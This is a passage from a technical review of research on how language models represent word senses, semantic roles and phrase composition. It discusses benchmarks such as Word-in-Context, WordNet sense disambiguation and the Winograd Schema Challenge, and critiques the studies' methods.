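In a model with two-way attention, later words can also change the vector of an earlier word. In *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, Storer and Zimmerman (2026) fed sentences one word at a time to RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and recorded how far the vectors of earlier words moved with each addition. Some were garden-path sentences, which lead the reader into a wrong interpretation that a later word overturns, as in "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. The vectors were disrupted around the word that overturned the first reading and then settled. A classifier could use these movements to tell garden-path sentences from plain versions of the same sentences almost perfectly, but it lost that ability when the researchers shuffled the order of the movements. A left-to-right model cannot revise its vector for "man" after reading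 later words.

### When similar vectors go with different behaviour

The late convergence of vectors is relevant to an older puzzle from *Lost in disambiguation* (2024), in which Capone and colleagues asked chat models to rate how similar two uses of a polyseme were. Scott and colleagues report that the models' ratings agreed moderately well with people's, but only weakly with the cosine similarity of the models' own vectors. The models behaved as if they could distinguish senses that their vectors barely separated.

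Scott and colleagues offer their findings as the explanation. If the vectors of two senses move together in the late layers while their effects on the output grow, then similarity between late vectors will poorly predict what the model does. This is plausible, and the toy example with softmax shows that it can happen, but they did not test it. Their models were not chat models, and they collected no ratings. A simpler explanation may be that a model rating two sentences produces its answer after reading both of them and the instruction, using the vectors of all those words. The cosine between two vectors for one word leaves most of that out, so there was little reason to expect it to agree with the rating.

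Either way, a high cosine similarity between two occurrences of a word is weak evidence that a model represents them as having the same meaning. This matters in practice because search engines and other programs often use such similarities to judge meaning. Rizwan and colleagues tested BERTScore, which grades a summary by comparing its word vectors with those of a reference text. They gave it genuine summaries and decoys that reused the wording without summarising anything, and in 64% of cases the decoy scored at least as high. With BARTScore, which uses the probabilities a model gives to the text, this happened in 20% of cases.

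The best alternative is less clear. Scott and colleagues suggest taking vectors from the middle layers, or combining similarity with the model's predictions, but they tested neither in a working search system. Rizwan and colleagues got their best results for whole sentences in the last few layers, often just before the final one.

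## Choosing the right dictionary sense

Researchers mostly use two tests to check directly whether a model picks the right meaning of a word like "bank", because the distance between two of the word's vectors does not show this. In Word-in-Context, the model classifies a word as having the same meaning or different meanings in two sentences. In word sense disambiguation, it picks the word's sense from a dictionary's list.

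### Same meaning or different

*WiC* (Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2019) introduced Word-in-Context, a task that tests whether a word has the same meaning in two contexts. For "bed" in "There's a lot of trash on the bed of the river" and "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep", the right answer is "different". For "air" in "Air pollution" and "Open a window and let in some air", it is "same".

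The sentences are usage examples from three dictionaries, chiefly WordNet, a large electronic dictionary used in most research on English word senses. A pair is labeled "same" if both sentences illustrate the same dictionary sense of the word, and "different" otherwise. The test has 1,400 pairs, half of each kind, so guessing scores 50%. A program that compares only the word's word2vec vectors does no better, because word2vec gives a word the same vector in every sentence.

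WordNet divides meanings very finely. It lists more than 40 senses of the verb "run", including "move fast" and "travel rapidly". Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados therefore removed pairs whose two senses were close neighbours in WordNet or fell into the same broad category, such as shapes or substances. Four people then judged 100 of the remaining pairs each, without a dictionary, and were right 80% of the time. On a sample of the removed pairs, two people averaged only 57%, which suggests that fluent readers could hardly tell that the dictionary treated those uses as different.

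The best model in their own comparison was the larger BERT, with 65.5%. It simply answered "same" if the cosine similarity of the two vectors exceeded a threshold. *Is Word Sense Disambiguation Dead in the LLM Era?* (Navigli, 2026) reports that later specialised systems reached 77.5%. That is close to the human score of 80%, but unlike the people tested, such systems can train on thousands of pairs and learn from them where dictionary editors tend to draw the line between senses.

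### One sense from WordNet's list

*Do Large Language Models Understand Word Senses?* (Meconi, Stirpe and colleagues, 2025) illustrates word sense disambiguation with the sentence "I heard parts of the building above my head cracking". The candidate senses of "building" are a structure with a roof and walls, the act of constructing something, the construction business, and the people inside a building.

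The standard test uses running text in which annotators chose a WordNet sense for the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In 2017, Raganato and colleagues merged five such collections. In 2022, Maru and colleagues corrected many of the labels and removed one collection and all words with only one sense, which left 4,917 items.

In running text, most words appear in their common senses. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes the newest version of the test, on which a program that always chooses a word's most frequent sense scores 61.6%, compared with about 25% for choosing at random. A system that scores 70% has therefore learned less about context than one might think from its score.

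### Level with the specialised systems

Before neural networks, programs rarely reached 70%. Systems built on BERT and similar models passed 80%, but progress then nearly stopped, and the best published scores on the 2017 labels stayed between about 79% and 83% for years.

Meconi and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a general chat model that OpenAI released in 2024, had drawn level. With three worked examples in the prompt, it scored 83.2 on the 2022 labels. ConSeC, one of the best systems trained specially for the task, scored 83.0. (These are F1 scores, which equal the percentage of correct answers when a system answers every item.)

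On 400 of the items, a human expert scored 91.25% and GPT-4o 82.5%, or 35 errors against 70. A second expert, working blind, sorted the errors into serious ones and borderline ones that were mainly due to WordNet's fine distinctions. GPT-4o made 25 serious errors and 45 borderline ones, while the human made 2 and 33. One of GPT-4o's serious errors was in a sentence about a stranger who "started to cross the street", where it chose the sense of "start" that means to jump in surprise. About two thirds of the gap therefore came from clear misreadings that WordNet's fine distinctions don't explain.

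Meconi and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to explain in its own words what a word meant in its sentence, without a list of senses to choose from. An expert rated 96% of the explanations good on a sample from the same test. This is some evidence that the model can produce a meaning and not just recognise one. The two tasks demand different precision, however, so we can't conclude that using the list lowered the model's score by 14 points. An explanation of "building" as the place where the speaker is standing could be rated good without distinguishing between WordNet's closely related senses. The expert did reject explanations that failed to give the word's meaning. For a sentence comparing a teacher to a family doctor, GPT-4o wrote about the importance of teachers without explaining what a teacher is.

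Writing new sentences with the word in the same sense was a little harder. In 4.5% of cases on the same test, at least one of GPT-4o's three sentences was clearly wrong. In one item, "ringers" meant people who ring church bells, but GPT-4o wrote about "ringers" at a chess tournament.

### The labels were wrong too

Philippov and colleagues suspected that many of the remaining errors were in the test itself. One sentence reads "American companies walked away with stakes in just two of the 10 auctioned fields". The sentence is about oil fields, but the 2022 label defined "fields" as pieces of cleared land, so a model that chose the right sense lost a point.

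To find such cases, they ran GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, in eight variants. At least six of the eight disagreed with the label on 363 items, which three professional dictionary writers then reviewed independently. If at least two reviewers chose the same sense, that sense became the label. The review changed 211 labels and confirmed 96. Philippov and colleagues dropped the other 56 items because either at least two reviewers thought no answer fitted or all three disagreed with one another.

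They then scored the same answers against all three generations of labels.

| Accuracy (%) on the same 4,861 items | 2017 labels | 2022 labels | 2026 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4 | 91.8 | 95.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2 | 92.1 | 94.9 |
| SANDWiCH (specialised, 2025) | 86.6 | 86.1 | 85.2 |
| ConSeC (specialised, 2021) | 81.8 | 84.2 | 84.9 |
| Always the most frequent sense | 58.9 | 61.3 | 61.6 |

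The differences among the top three models are too small to rank them. (A safety filter stopped Claude Fable 5 from answering 297 items, so an older Claude model answered those.) A specialised system was still ahead of all three on the 2017 labels, but the general models lead by about six points on the 2022 labels, which Maru's team corrected before these models existed. Their lead therefore doesn't depend on the 2026 review, although the 95% figure does.

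Bad training labels had also lowered the scores of the specialised systems, which train on SemCor, a collection of about 226,000 words with sense labels. When Philippov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, 21% of the labels changed. They retrained ConSeC on the new labels and changed nothing else. Its score rose from 82.3% to 87.6% on the 2022 test labels and from 81.6% to 84.1% on the 2017 labels. If ConSeC had merely learned GPT-5.5's labelling patterns, it should have done worse on the 2017 labels, which people had assigned years earlier.

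### How far to trust the 95%

Choosing a meaning from a list is easier than coming up with one, so Philippov and colleagues treat the models' scores as upper limits. The list also began with the most frequent sense, so a model could have gained points by favouring the first option. The researchers therefore gave five models the same senses in random order. Always choosing the first option would now have scored 25.2% instead of 61.6%, but the models' scores fell by only 0.23 points on average. When a sense moved to a different place in the list, the models still chose it about 95% of the time. This rules out position as an explanation for the high scores.

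The test doesn't measure whether a model can notice that no listed meaning fits, which readers do all the time. In a sentence wishing that political leaders were "mute", the only sense WordNet listed for the word was being unable to speak because of hereditary deafness. All three reviewers declined to answer, so the item was removed and no model was scored on whether it noticed the problem.

The choice of items for review is a bigger worry, because a label could change only where GPT-5.5 had disputed it. The changes were therefore bound to favour GPT-5.5, and they turned 190 of its wrong answers into right ones and only 5 of its right answers into wrong ones. Claude Fable 5 is a better check, because its developer released it after the selection. It gained 177 correct answers and lost 17. On the reviewed items that stayed in the test, it also scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5, 68.1% against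 66.1%.

The reviewers saw highlights on the senses that earlier annotators or the selecting models had found plausible, but they did not see the old label, the models' choices or one another's answers. They were told not to treat a highlight as a hint, but nobody measured whether they followed this instruction.

None of this catches errors that the models share with the old labels, because no human looked at the other 4,554 items. Philippov and colleagues had five other families of models check them, and there were only 16 labels that all five judged wrong. But models tend to make the same mistakes. For example, all three top models took "negotiation" in "negotiation text" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers chose the activity of negotiating. If 1% of the unreviewed labels were wrong and GPT-5.5 had given the same wrong answers, its true score would be about 94.7%. A random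 sample reviewed by lexicographers would show roughly how many of these labels are wrong, and Philippov and colleagues say they intend to collect one.

Five of the seven authors also have a commercial interest, because they work at Glite, whose language-learning product teaches words sense by sense. One of the three lexicographers is an author too. Under the two-of-three rule, she could not decide a label alone, and the other two had no further role in the work. Philippov and colleagues have published every reviewer's choice, so others can check the labels. The 95% figure is based on WordNet's senses, which Glite does not control. The company's interest matters more for the results on broader senses, because these use a grouping that Glite made for its own product.

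### When experts disagree

The lexicographers often disagreed with one another. All three chose the same WordNet sense for only 35.5% of the 363 items. Fleiss' kappa is a standard way to express agreement among several people after subtracting what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Two reviewers picked at random agreed on an item about 54.4% of the time. Philippov and colleagues estimated chance agreement at only about 1.5% because they counted each sense of each word as a separate category. This gives a score of (0.544 − 0.015) / (1 − 0.015), or 0.537. When they instead accounted for the number of senses available for each word, the score fell to 0.43. Both scores are for disputed items and would be higher for ordinary ones.

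Many of the disagreements were over minor differences in meaning. In a news report on a court ruling, two reviewers chose the everyday sense of "evidence" and one chose the legal sense. For "says" before a quotation, they disagreed about whether the speaker had said the words aloud, which readers can't tell from the text and few would ask.

Philippov and colleagues regraded the same answers with Glite's grouping, which merges close senses into one. All three reviewers now agreed on 63.1% of the items, and kappa rose to 0.740. The models' scores also rose. GPT-5.5's accuracy on the reviewed items that remained in the test went from 66.1% to 87.0%.

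Part of this improvement is automatic, because merging two senses can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. To measure this effect, Philippov and colleagues merged senses at random 1,000 times, keeping the number and size of the groups the same. Random merging raised the models' accuracy by 9 to 10 points on average, while Glite's grouping raised it by 19 to 22. So roughly half of the gain comes from having fewer answers to choose from. The rest arises because Glite's grouping merges the senses that both lexicographers and models tend to confuse.

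On the reviewed items, the top models averaged 66% with WordNet's own senses, between 78% and 81% with three public groupings of those senses, and 87% with Glite's grouping. Grouping raised the scores each time, but the size of the gain depends on who grouped the senses.

With WordNet's fine senses, the models agreed with the lexicographers slightly less than the lexicographers agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.55 versus 0.60, a statistically significant difference). With broader senses, the difference disappeared. On these items, the models are about as good as experts at telling clearly different meanings apart, and somewhat worse at the distinctions experts find hard.

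### Does a word have a fixed list of senses?

A list of two senses works well for "bank" when it appears near "river" or "loan". "Evidence" and "say" are harder to divide into senses, and dictionaries disagree on how to do it. For 100 words with several meanings, WordNet lists an average of 4.44 senses per word, while five professional dictionaries average 3.24. The lists depend on editors' decisions as well as on the language. The lexicographer Adam Kilgarriff titled a 1997 paper "I Don't Believe in Word Senses".

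One alternative is to have people rate how well each sense fits. One reviewer thought that two senses of "fundamental" fitted perfectly in "fundamental insights" about cancer, because the insights were both about basic principles and far-reaching. On a scale, both senses could get top marks. Philippov and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Katrin Erk and others, which found that people's judgements of meaning were graded and did not fall into clear categories. A later study found that only some words' uses form neat clusters, so "bank" may have a short list of senses even if "say" does not.

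Graded judgements also have problems. In an older test, ten people rated the similarity of two words in context from 0 to 10. Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados calculated that any two people's ratings correlated at only 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement. One person's ratings and the average of the others' correlated at 0.52. Word2vec, which ignores context, reached 0.65, partly because most items compared two different words, which required little attention to context. This is why Word-in-Context uses the same word twice and asks for a yes or no answer.

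Grindrod (2026) argues in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy* that transformers leave room for words to have standing meanings, because attention starts from a vector that is the same each time a word occurs. In the philosophical debate over how much context contributes to meaning, semantic minimalists hold that words have such stable meanings, and that context affects what a sentence literally means only through a few words such as "I" and "this". Contextualists hold that the interpretation of any sentence can change with its context. Transformers also seem to support this view, because attention changes the vector of every word in every sentence.

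Grindrod makes a similar argument about polysemes such as "mouse". On one view, people store a core meaning and derive the word's uses from it, while on another, the uses form a continuous range without boundaries. He argues that transformers combine the two. Such a theory doesn't require a list of senses. Dictionary entries would be convenient divisions of a range of possible meanings, which fits the lexicographers' trouble with "evidence".

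The argument's weak point is the step from vectors to meanings. Grindrod assumes that models interpret the sentences they process, and that they do so by giving each word a contextual vector. He admits that this is controversial. A transformer uses its vectors to predict words, and they encode grammar and topic along with anything one could call meaning, which is why Scott and colleagues' swaps could not isolate a word's sense. The fact that vectors vary continuously is also weak evidence that meanings do, because a continuous vector can encode a choice between two separate senses.

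In a left-to-right model, the vector for "bank" is the same in "The bank approved" and "The bank flooded", so if that vector were the word's meaning in context, "bank" would mean the same in both. One could reply that the meaning is spread over the vectors of later words, but then it would no longer belong to the word as the theory describes.

Grindrod's more cautious position is that even if language models do not interpret anything, they can serve as scientific models of a system that does, and show one way in which stable word meanings and context could work together. The objection does not apply to this position, which leaves open whether people's minds work that way.

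### Rare senses

Navigli argues that testing how well models choose senses is still a good way to find weaknesses that general measures miss, even if the lists are partly arbitrary and the best models score near 95%. His reason is that models tend to choose a word's common meaning when the text calls for a rare one. He accepts, however, that translation programs and chatbots no longer need a separate component for choosing senses.

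His evidence comes from tests that contain few easy items. On sentences from 42 subject areas, GPT-4o scored 76.8, compared with about 83 on the standard test. On a set of especially difficult items, it scored 45.6. In a test of translation from English, GPT-4 translated ambiguous words suitably in about 70% of cases, and in about 60% for some languages. Translations can score well on standard measures while getting such words wrong, because the scores are based on the whole text. In another experiment, researchers replaced the ambiguous word with an invented one and kept the original senses as options, so that only the context could indicate the right sense. GPT-4's accuracy fell to about 56%.

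These results are not equally strong. The difficult set consists of items that every specialised system had got wrong, so most of those systems score zero on it. Such items are also the most likely to be mislabelled, so 45.6 may understate GPT-4o's ability. Navigli gives no human score for the invented words, and people might find them hard too. He also worked on several of these studies, including the one on GPT-4o.

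The models in his survey are also older than the ones that Philippov and colleagues tested, and the newer ones show no overall bias towards common senses. When the most frequent sense was listed first, five leading models chose it for an average of about 58% of items, slightly less than the 61.6% for which it was correct. The models may still fail on particular rare senses, but Philippov and colleagues do not report accuracy on those separately. Navigli recommends doing so, and also reporting results by subject area and for languages other than English.

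## The same words with different roles: who did what to whom

"The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" use the same words in the same senses, so knowing those senses is not enough to tell who bit whom. "The man was bitten by the dog" mentions the man first but describes the same event as "the dog bit the man", with the same semantic roles, the parts that people and things play in an event. In both, the dog is the agent, the one that acts (unrelated to AI agents), and the man is the patient, the one acted on.

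Models that track different things would group these sentences differently.

| What the model tracks | "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" | "The dog bit the man" and "the man was bitten by the dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Only which words occur | Identical | Similar, apart from "was", "by" and "bitten" |
| Only the grammatical construction | Identical | Different |
| Only who did what to whom | Different | Identical |

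The two active sentences are similar in both words and grammar, which tends to make their vectors similar. If a model's vector for "the dog bit the man" is still closer to its vector for the passive sentence, then roles must strongly affect those vectors.

### Overall similarity follows words and grammar

Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, ran this comparison on four models. To keep plausibility from giving away the roles, they used sentences in which either person could be the agent. They wrote 94, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four variants of each:

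- roles swapped: "The author saved the lawyer"
- same roles, passive: "The author was saved by the lawyer"
- near-synonyms, same roles and grammar: "The attorney rescued the writer"
- near-synonyms, roles swapped, passive: "The attorney was rescued by the writer"

Denning and colleagues chose four models trained only to predict words, without later training on human feedback: BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Persimmon (8 billion). They took one vector per sentence, using the full stop's vector for the three left-to-right models, since it can draw on the whole sentence, and the vector for a marker that precedes the text for BERT. They rescaled each entry so that a few unusually large ones would not dominate, then measured cosine similarity.

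In all four models, the original sentence was closer to the version with swapped roles than to the passive version with the same meaning. The pattern was least consistent in Llama 2, where Denning and colleagues still estimate that 77% to 91% of such sentences would show it.

People did the opposite when Denning and colleagues asked 117 of them to rate the similarity of sentence pairs from 1 to 100. They rated the passive version as highly as the active one with near-synonyms. They rated the version with swapped roles no higher than the one in which words, grammar and roles had all changed.

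Denning and colleagues conclude that grammar influences the models' vectors more than roles do. But the experiment can't fully separate the effect of grammar from the effect of words, because the swapped sentence contains exactly the words of the original and the passive one adds "was" and "by". Words clearly mattered, since in every model both variants that reused the original nouns and verb were closer to the original than the active near-synonym version, which had the same roles and grammar as the original.

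The comparison with people is also uneven, because people judged similarity after reading both sentences, while a cosine measures the similarity of two vectors. Denning and colleagues decided against questioning the models, partly because a model might fail by misunderstanding a term like "agent". But the question people answered about similarity contained no such term, and a researcher could ask a chat model the same question. Researchers can also test for roles in plain words, as *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) does with questions like "Who took a walk?"

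### Present but outweighed

A vector can clearly encode roles even if they hardly affect its overall similarity to other vectors. Suppose a sentence vector has three entries. The first is 1 if the dog is the agent and −1 if the man is. The second is 3 for an active sentence and −3 for a passive one. The third is 10 for any sentence about a dog, a man and a bite.

- "the dog bit the man" = (1, 3, 10)
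- "the man bit the dog" = (−1, 3, 10)
- "the man was bitten by the dog" = (1, −3, 10)

The cosine between the first two vectors is (−1 + 9 + 100) / 110, or 0.98. Between the first and third it is (1 − 9 + 100) / 110, or 0.84. The sentences with opposite meanings therefore have the higher cosine similarity, but a probe that reads only the first entry of each vector would always identify who bit whom.

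Denning and colleagues looked for information of this kind in a second experiment. They needed harder sentences because a classifier could pass on the first set by learning that the roles are the same if the nouns come in opposite orders and only one sentence contains "by". The new set had 1,200 sentences, made from 50 sets of nouns and 12 constructions, each with both assignments of roles. The constructions ranged from "The man gave the woman the milk" to "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". A linear classifier received the difference between two sentences' vectors and had to decide whether the roles matched. The researchers trained it on ten constructions and tested it on the other two.

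Accuracy was mostly below 60%, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-2's fifth layer did best, with an average between 59% and 67%. Even there, accuracy ranged from 32% to 99.5% depending on which two constructions the classifier had not seen, so the classifier had not found a general marker of roles.

The classifier's task may explain part of the weakness. In the toy example, subtracting the first entries gives 0 when the roles match and either 2 or −2 when they are reversed, depending on which sentence comes first. A linear classifier applies a single cutoff, which can't separate 0 from both 2 and −2. If either sentence were equally likely to come first, a linear classifier could be expected to get at most 75% right, however clearly the model encoded roles. The 99.5% result suggests that the pairs came in some consistent order, but Denning and colleagues don't describe it. Training a probe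 to name the agent of one sentence at a time would be simpler.

Roles were much easier to find in BERT's attention weights. Each of BERT's layers runs 12 attention operations in parallel, called heads, for a total of 144. For each head, Denning and colleagues gave a classifier only the weights between a sentence's main words. The classifier was right 79% of the time with the best head, and its accuracy barely changed with how much the two sentences differed in grammar. In that head, the verb gave more weight to the agent than to the patient, and the patient gave more weight to the agent than the agent gave to the patient. This held across most of the constructions, active and passive.

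So BERT, at least, extracts some information about who did what to whom. This is compatible with the weak results from its vectors, because one head's output is only a small part of what each layer adds to a vector. Denning and colleagues could not run the same analysis on the left-to-right models, because a word in those models has no attention weights for later words. They also did not test whether BERT uses this head, for example by disabling it and checking BERT's predictions, and they leave such tests to future work.

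### Telling the agent from the first noun

Results from newer models seem to differ. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, trained linear probes on the full stop's vector in three left-to-right models, OLMo-2-13B, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B. The sentences all had the form "the actor will see the chef", with 77 occupations and five verbs. Separate probes for the subject, verb and object identified the right word with high accuracy in every model.

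These models are larger and more recent than Denning and colleagues', which may explain some of the difference, but the question was also easier. In every sentence of the set, the agent is also the subject and the second word, like "actor" in "the actor will see the chef", so a vector that recorded only the second word would be enough to answer the question. Given "the man was bitten by the dog", a probe trained this way might well identify the subject, "man", when the agent is "dog".

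### A vector that keeps words in their roles

Adding up one vector per word doesn't preserve who bit whom. If "dog" is (2, 1) and "man" is (1, 3), their sum is (3, 4) in either order. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes that networks avoid this problem by using something close to a tensor product representation. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist and co-author of the paper, introduced tensor product representations in 1990.

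In this scheme each role has a vector too. The tensor product of a word and a role multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. If the agent role is (1, 0) and the patient role is (0, 1), then

- "dog" as agent = (2, 1, 0, 0)
- "man" as patient = (0, 0, 1, 3)

Adding these gives (2, 1, 1, 3) for both "the dog bit the man" and the passive sentence, and (1, 3, 2, 1) for "the man bit the dog". The last two entries represent the patient. In a real network the entries would not be laid out so neatly, so McCoy and colleagues allow for a further linear transformation that mixes them, which a linear probe can still undo.

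To test the proposal, they fitted an encoding of this form to a network's vectors, replaced the originals with the fitted vectors, and checked whether the network still gave the right output. They began with small networks trained to reverse lists of letters. An encoding that recorded each letter's position from both ends worked for at least 99.98% of the test lists, while one that recorded only which letters were present did badly. The encoding without positions did work well for networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order is irrelevant. This suggests that networks keep track of order when the task requires it.

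McCoy and colleagues found that the scheme also closely approximates vectors in seven large language models, including GPT-OSS-20B. It worked even for combinations left out of the fitting. For example, an encoding fitted without any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject still matched the model's vectors for such sentences. This is evidence against the idea that a model stores "scientist as subject" and "scientist as object" as unrelated items.

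### Changing the roles inside the model

A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the arrangement. Zhang and McCoy tested this with activation patching on prompts such as "the linguist will see the student. the student will be seen by the", which a model should complete with "linguist". They copied vectors from this run into one where the first sentence was about an actor. In OLMo, replacing the subject's vector moved the answer towards "linguist" in the early layers, but in the late layers only patching the last word had this effect. They also computed replacement vectors from a fitted tensor product encoding instead of copying them. In all three models, the effects of these vectors had a correlation above 0.999 with those of ordinary patching.

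Although the prompt moves from an active sentence to a passive one, a model could complete it correctly without tracking roles, by naming whichever person the second sentence hasn't mentioned yet. The patch doesn't test roles either, because it replaces one noun with another and leaves the roles unchanged. The result shows that the model uses the noun's identity and that this information reaches the end of the prompt, but not that the model computed who saw whom.

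McCoy and colleagues' edits come closer to testing for roles, because they keep the words and change only their arrangement. In the vectors for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", they moved "clever" from the subject's adjective slot to the object's. The network then behaved as if it had processed "the doctor helped the clever lawyer". A model that tracked only which words occur would have no arrangement to edit. The change in behavior also shows that the network uses the arrangement, which a probe alone could not have shown.

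In that sentence, however, the subject is again the agent. The edit shows that the model uses a record of which adjective goes with which noun in which grammatical position. To show that it uses semantic roles themselves, a researcher could use active sentences to learn an edit that turns the agent into the patient, then apply it to "the man was bitten by the dog". If the model then answered that the man did the biting, the edit would have changed something that active and passive sentences share.

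### Where words become phrases

Before a model can work out who bit whom, it has to combine "the" and "dog" into something that refers to one animal. Many words also reach the model in pieces, so "mammal" may arrive as "m", "amm" and "al". In *Where Do LLMs Compose Meaning?*, Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2026) looked for the layer at which models join such parts.

Their method runs a model up to a chosen layer, merges the vectors that belong to one word or phrase into a single vector, and runs the remaining layers on the shorter sequence. If the model already treats the word or phrase as a unit at that layer, merging should do little harm. They merged the vectors by averaging them, adding them, taking the largest value of each entry, or keeping only the last vector. A separate parsing program marked the phrases.

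The models had to name a word from its definition, give a synonym, and give a more general term, such as "animal" for "cat". None of these tasks depends on semantic roles. Aljaafari and colleagues scored only items that a model had got right before the intervention, so every score started at 100%. The table shows how many percentage points the models lost on the definition task when the researchers merged by averaging.

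| Model | What they merged | Near the first layer | A quarter of the way up | Three quarters up | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | Words | 9.2 | 4.9 | 2.6 | 0.1 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Words | 12.3 | 8.6 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | Words | 25.0 | 5.9 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Gemma 2B | Words | 23.5 | 16.2 | 31.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-2 Large | Phrases | 89.9 | 78.2 | 42.1 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Phrases | 94.4 | 89.9 | 74.7 | 62.2 |

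Merging by phrase damaged Llama and Gemma so badly that Aljaafari and colleagues left out those results. The small losses from merging by word should be interpreted cautiously, because most words in a definition are already a single piece. In GPT-2, merging by word shortened the definitions by only about 3%. It shortened the synonym prompts by about 27%, and GPT-2 Large lost 98 points on those prompts near the first layer.

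Aljaafari and colleagues think models spread the work of combining pieces into words and phrases over the whole depth of the network. They conclude that meaning doesn't build up steadily from pieces to words to phrases, and that no single layer does the combining. Their explanation is that training rewards only the final prediction, so nothing pushes the early layers to combine the pieces, and they mostly pass them along. Neighbouring pieces also share little information, so merging them early destroys much of what later layers would have used.

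### Disruption or composition?

Merging can lower a model's accuracy simply because the later layers receive vectors unlike any they received in training. At the last layer, there is nothing left to combine, but merging phrases there by averaging still lowered Qwen's accuracy by 62 points, while keeping only the last vector of each phrase lowered it by about 2. Averaging mixes the final vector, from which the model makes its prediction, with its neighbours, so the 62-point drop is not evidence of where Qwen combines words.

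Aljaafari and colleagues ran three controls using models they had trained further on the task, but only for merging by word and only on definitions. The figures here are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, a quarter of the way up its layers, averaged over the four ways of merging.

| What they did to the vectors | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Merged by word | 68.9 |
| Merged by word, then restored to their original length (the vector's size, not its number of entries) | 67.1 |
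| Merged in random groups | 39.0 |
| Merged by word, then copied back into every original position | 3.0 |

Merging random groups of pieces lowered performance more than merging the pieces of a word, so Aljaafari and colleagues argue that the losses reflect sensitivity to linguistic structure and not mere disruption. The comparison does show that the pieces of one word belong together more than random pieces do, which, if anything, suggests that the model has begun to treat words as units. But it doesn't explain why performance still fell by 31 points when the right pieces were merged.

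The last row suggests disruption. Copying the merged vectors back into every position neither adds nor removes information about the words, but accuracy fell from 69% to 3%, so the difference must come from the form in which the later layers received that information. The result is even stranger in GPT-2 Large, where the same control should have left nearly every vector in a definition unchanged. Accuracy there fell from 92% to 10%, so the procedure itself may have been faulty.

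Even if disruption caused none of the drop, the drop would not show that a model had failed to combine the words. Merging tests whether a single vector can represent a phrase at a given layer, but a transformer could understand "the dog" without storing it that way. It can keep the words' vectors separate and use attention to bring information from each into a later word's vector, much as BERT's verbs gave more weight to the agent.

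## Pronouns and sentences with more than one reading

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big", grammar doesn't settle whether "it" refers to the trophy or the suitcase. Readers choose the trophy, but if "small" replaces "big", they choose the suitcase. They rely on knowing that an object doesn't fit when it is too big or its container is too small, which the sentence doesn't state.

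*The Winograd Schema Challenge* (Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, 2012) proposed a collection of such pairs of sentences as a test of whether a machine can think. The test is named after Terry Winograd, whose 1972 thesis contained a pair in which town councillors refuse demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated it. In Alan Turing's older test, a judge holds a typed conversation and guesses whether the other party is a machine. Levesque and colleagues objected that a program can get through such a conversation with jokes and evasions. A question with two possible answers prevents this, and anyone can mark it.

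### Why the sentences come in pairs

A program might pick the right noun without understanding anything, for instance by always choosing the noun nearest to the pronoun. The pairs guard against this because any rule that ignores the changed word gives the same answer to both sentences, so it gets one wrong. The test uses one randomly chosen sentence from each pair, so such a rule scores 50% on average, the same as guessing.

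A program could still answer some pairs correctly from the changed word alone, so Levesque and colleagues rejected pairs like "The women stopped taking the pills because they were pregnant", in which "pregnant" changes to "carcinogenic". Only women can be pregnant, and only pills can be carcinogenic. They also rejected "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", since people associate racecars with speed, and recommended using a delivery truck instead. They described good pairs as "Google-proof", meaning that counting which words occur together in a large body of text shouldn't help. For example, trophies and suitcases can both be big or small.

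They concluded from this that a program could beat guessing only by working out what was going on in the sentence. The argument rules out simple word counts, but a program that has learned much subtler regularities from text might still beat guessing without working this out, and by the end of the decade there were many such programs.

In a left-to-right model, the vector for "it" can't encode which noun the pronoun refers to, because "big" or "small" comes later in the sentence. A probe would have to use the vectors for "big" or "small" and any words after it.

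### From guessing to 90% in three years

Kocijan, Davis and colleagues (2022) recount the challenge's later history in *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*. Davis wrote most of the pairs, at about three an hour, and researchers settled on a standard set of 273 sentences. At the only competition, in 2016, six programs attempted 60 pronoun problems taken from published writing, and the best scored 58%. In 2018, systems built on BERT scored no higher on a version of the test than they would have by always giving the most common answer. In May 2019 Kocijan and others reached 72.5% on the standard set, and in November another team reached 90.1%, compared with around 95% for people.

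Davis and Morgenstern, who had helped design the test, co-wrote this history and accept that solving the pairs doesn't show common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis of this by email in 2011. He expected engineers to find clever tricks for this one narrow kind of sentence without making progress on the problem of understanding.

Some of the sentences were also easier than their writers had thought. Trichelair and colleagues found in 2018 that 37 of the 273 contain a helpful word association. In one, a tree crashes through the roof of a house in a storm, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. The word "repaired" is associated with roofs more than with trees. But these sentences explain little of the 90%, because a program that got all 37 right by association and guessed the other 236 would score about 57%.

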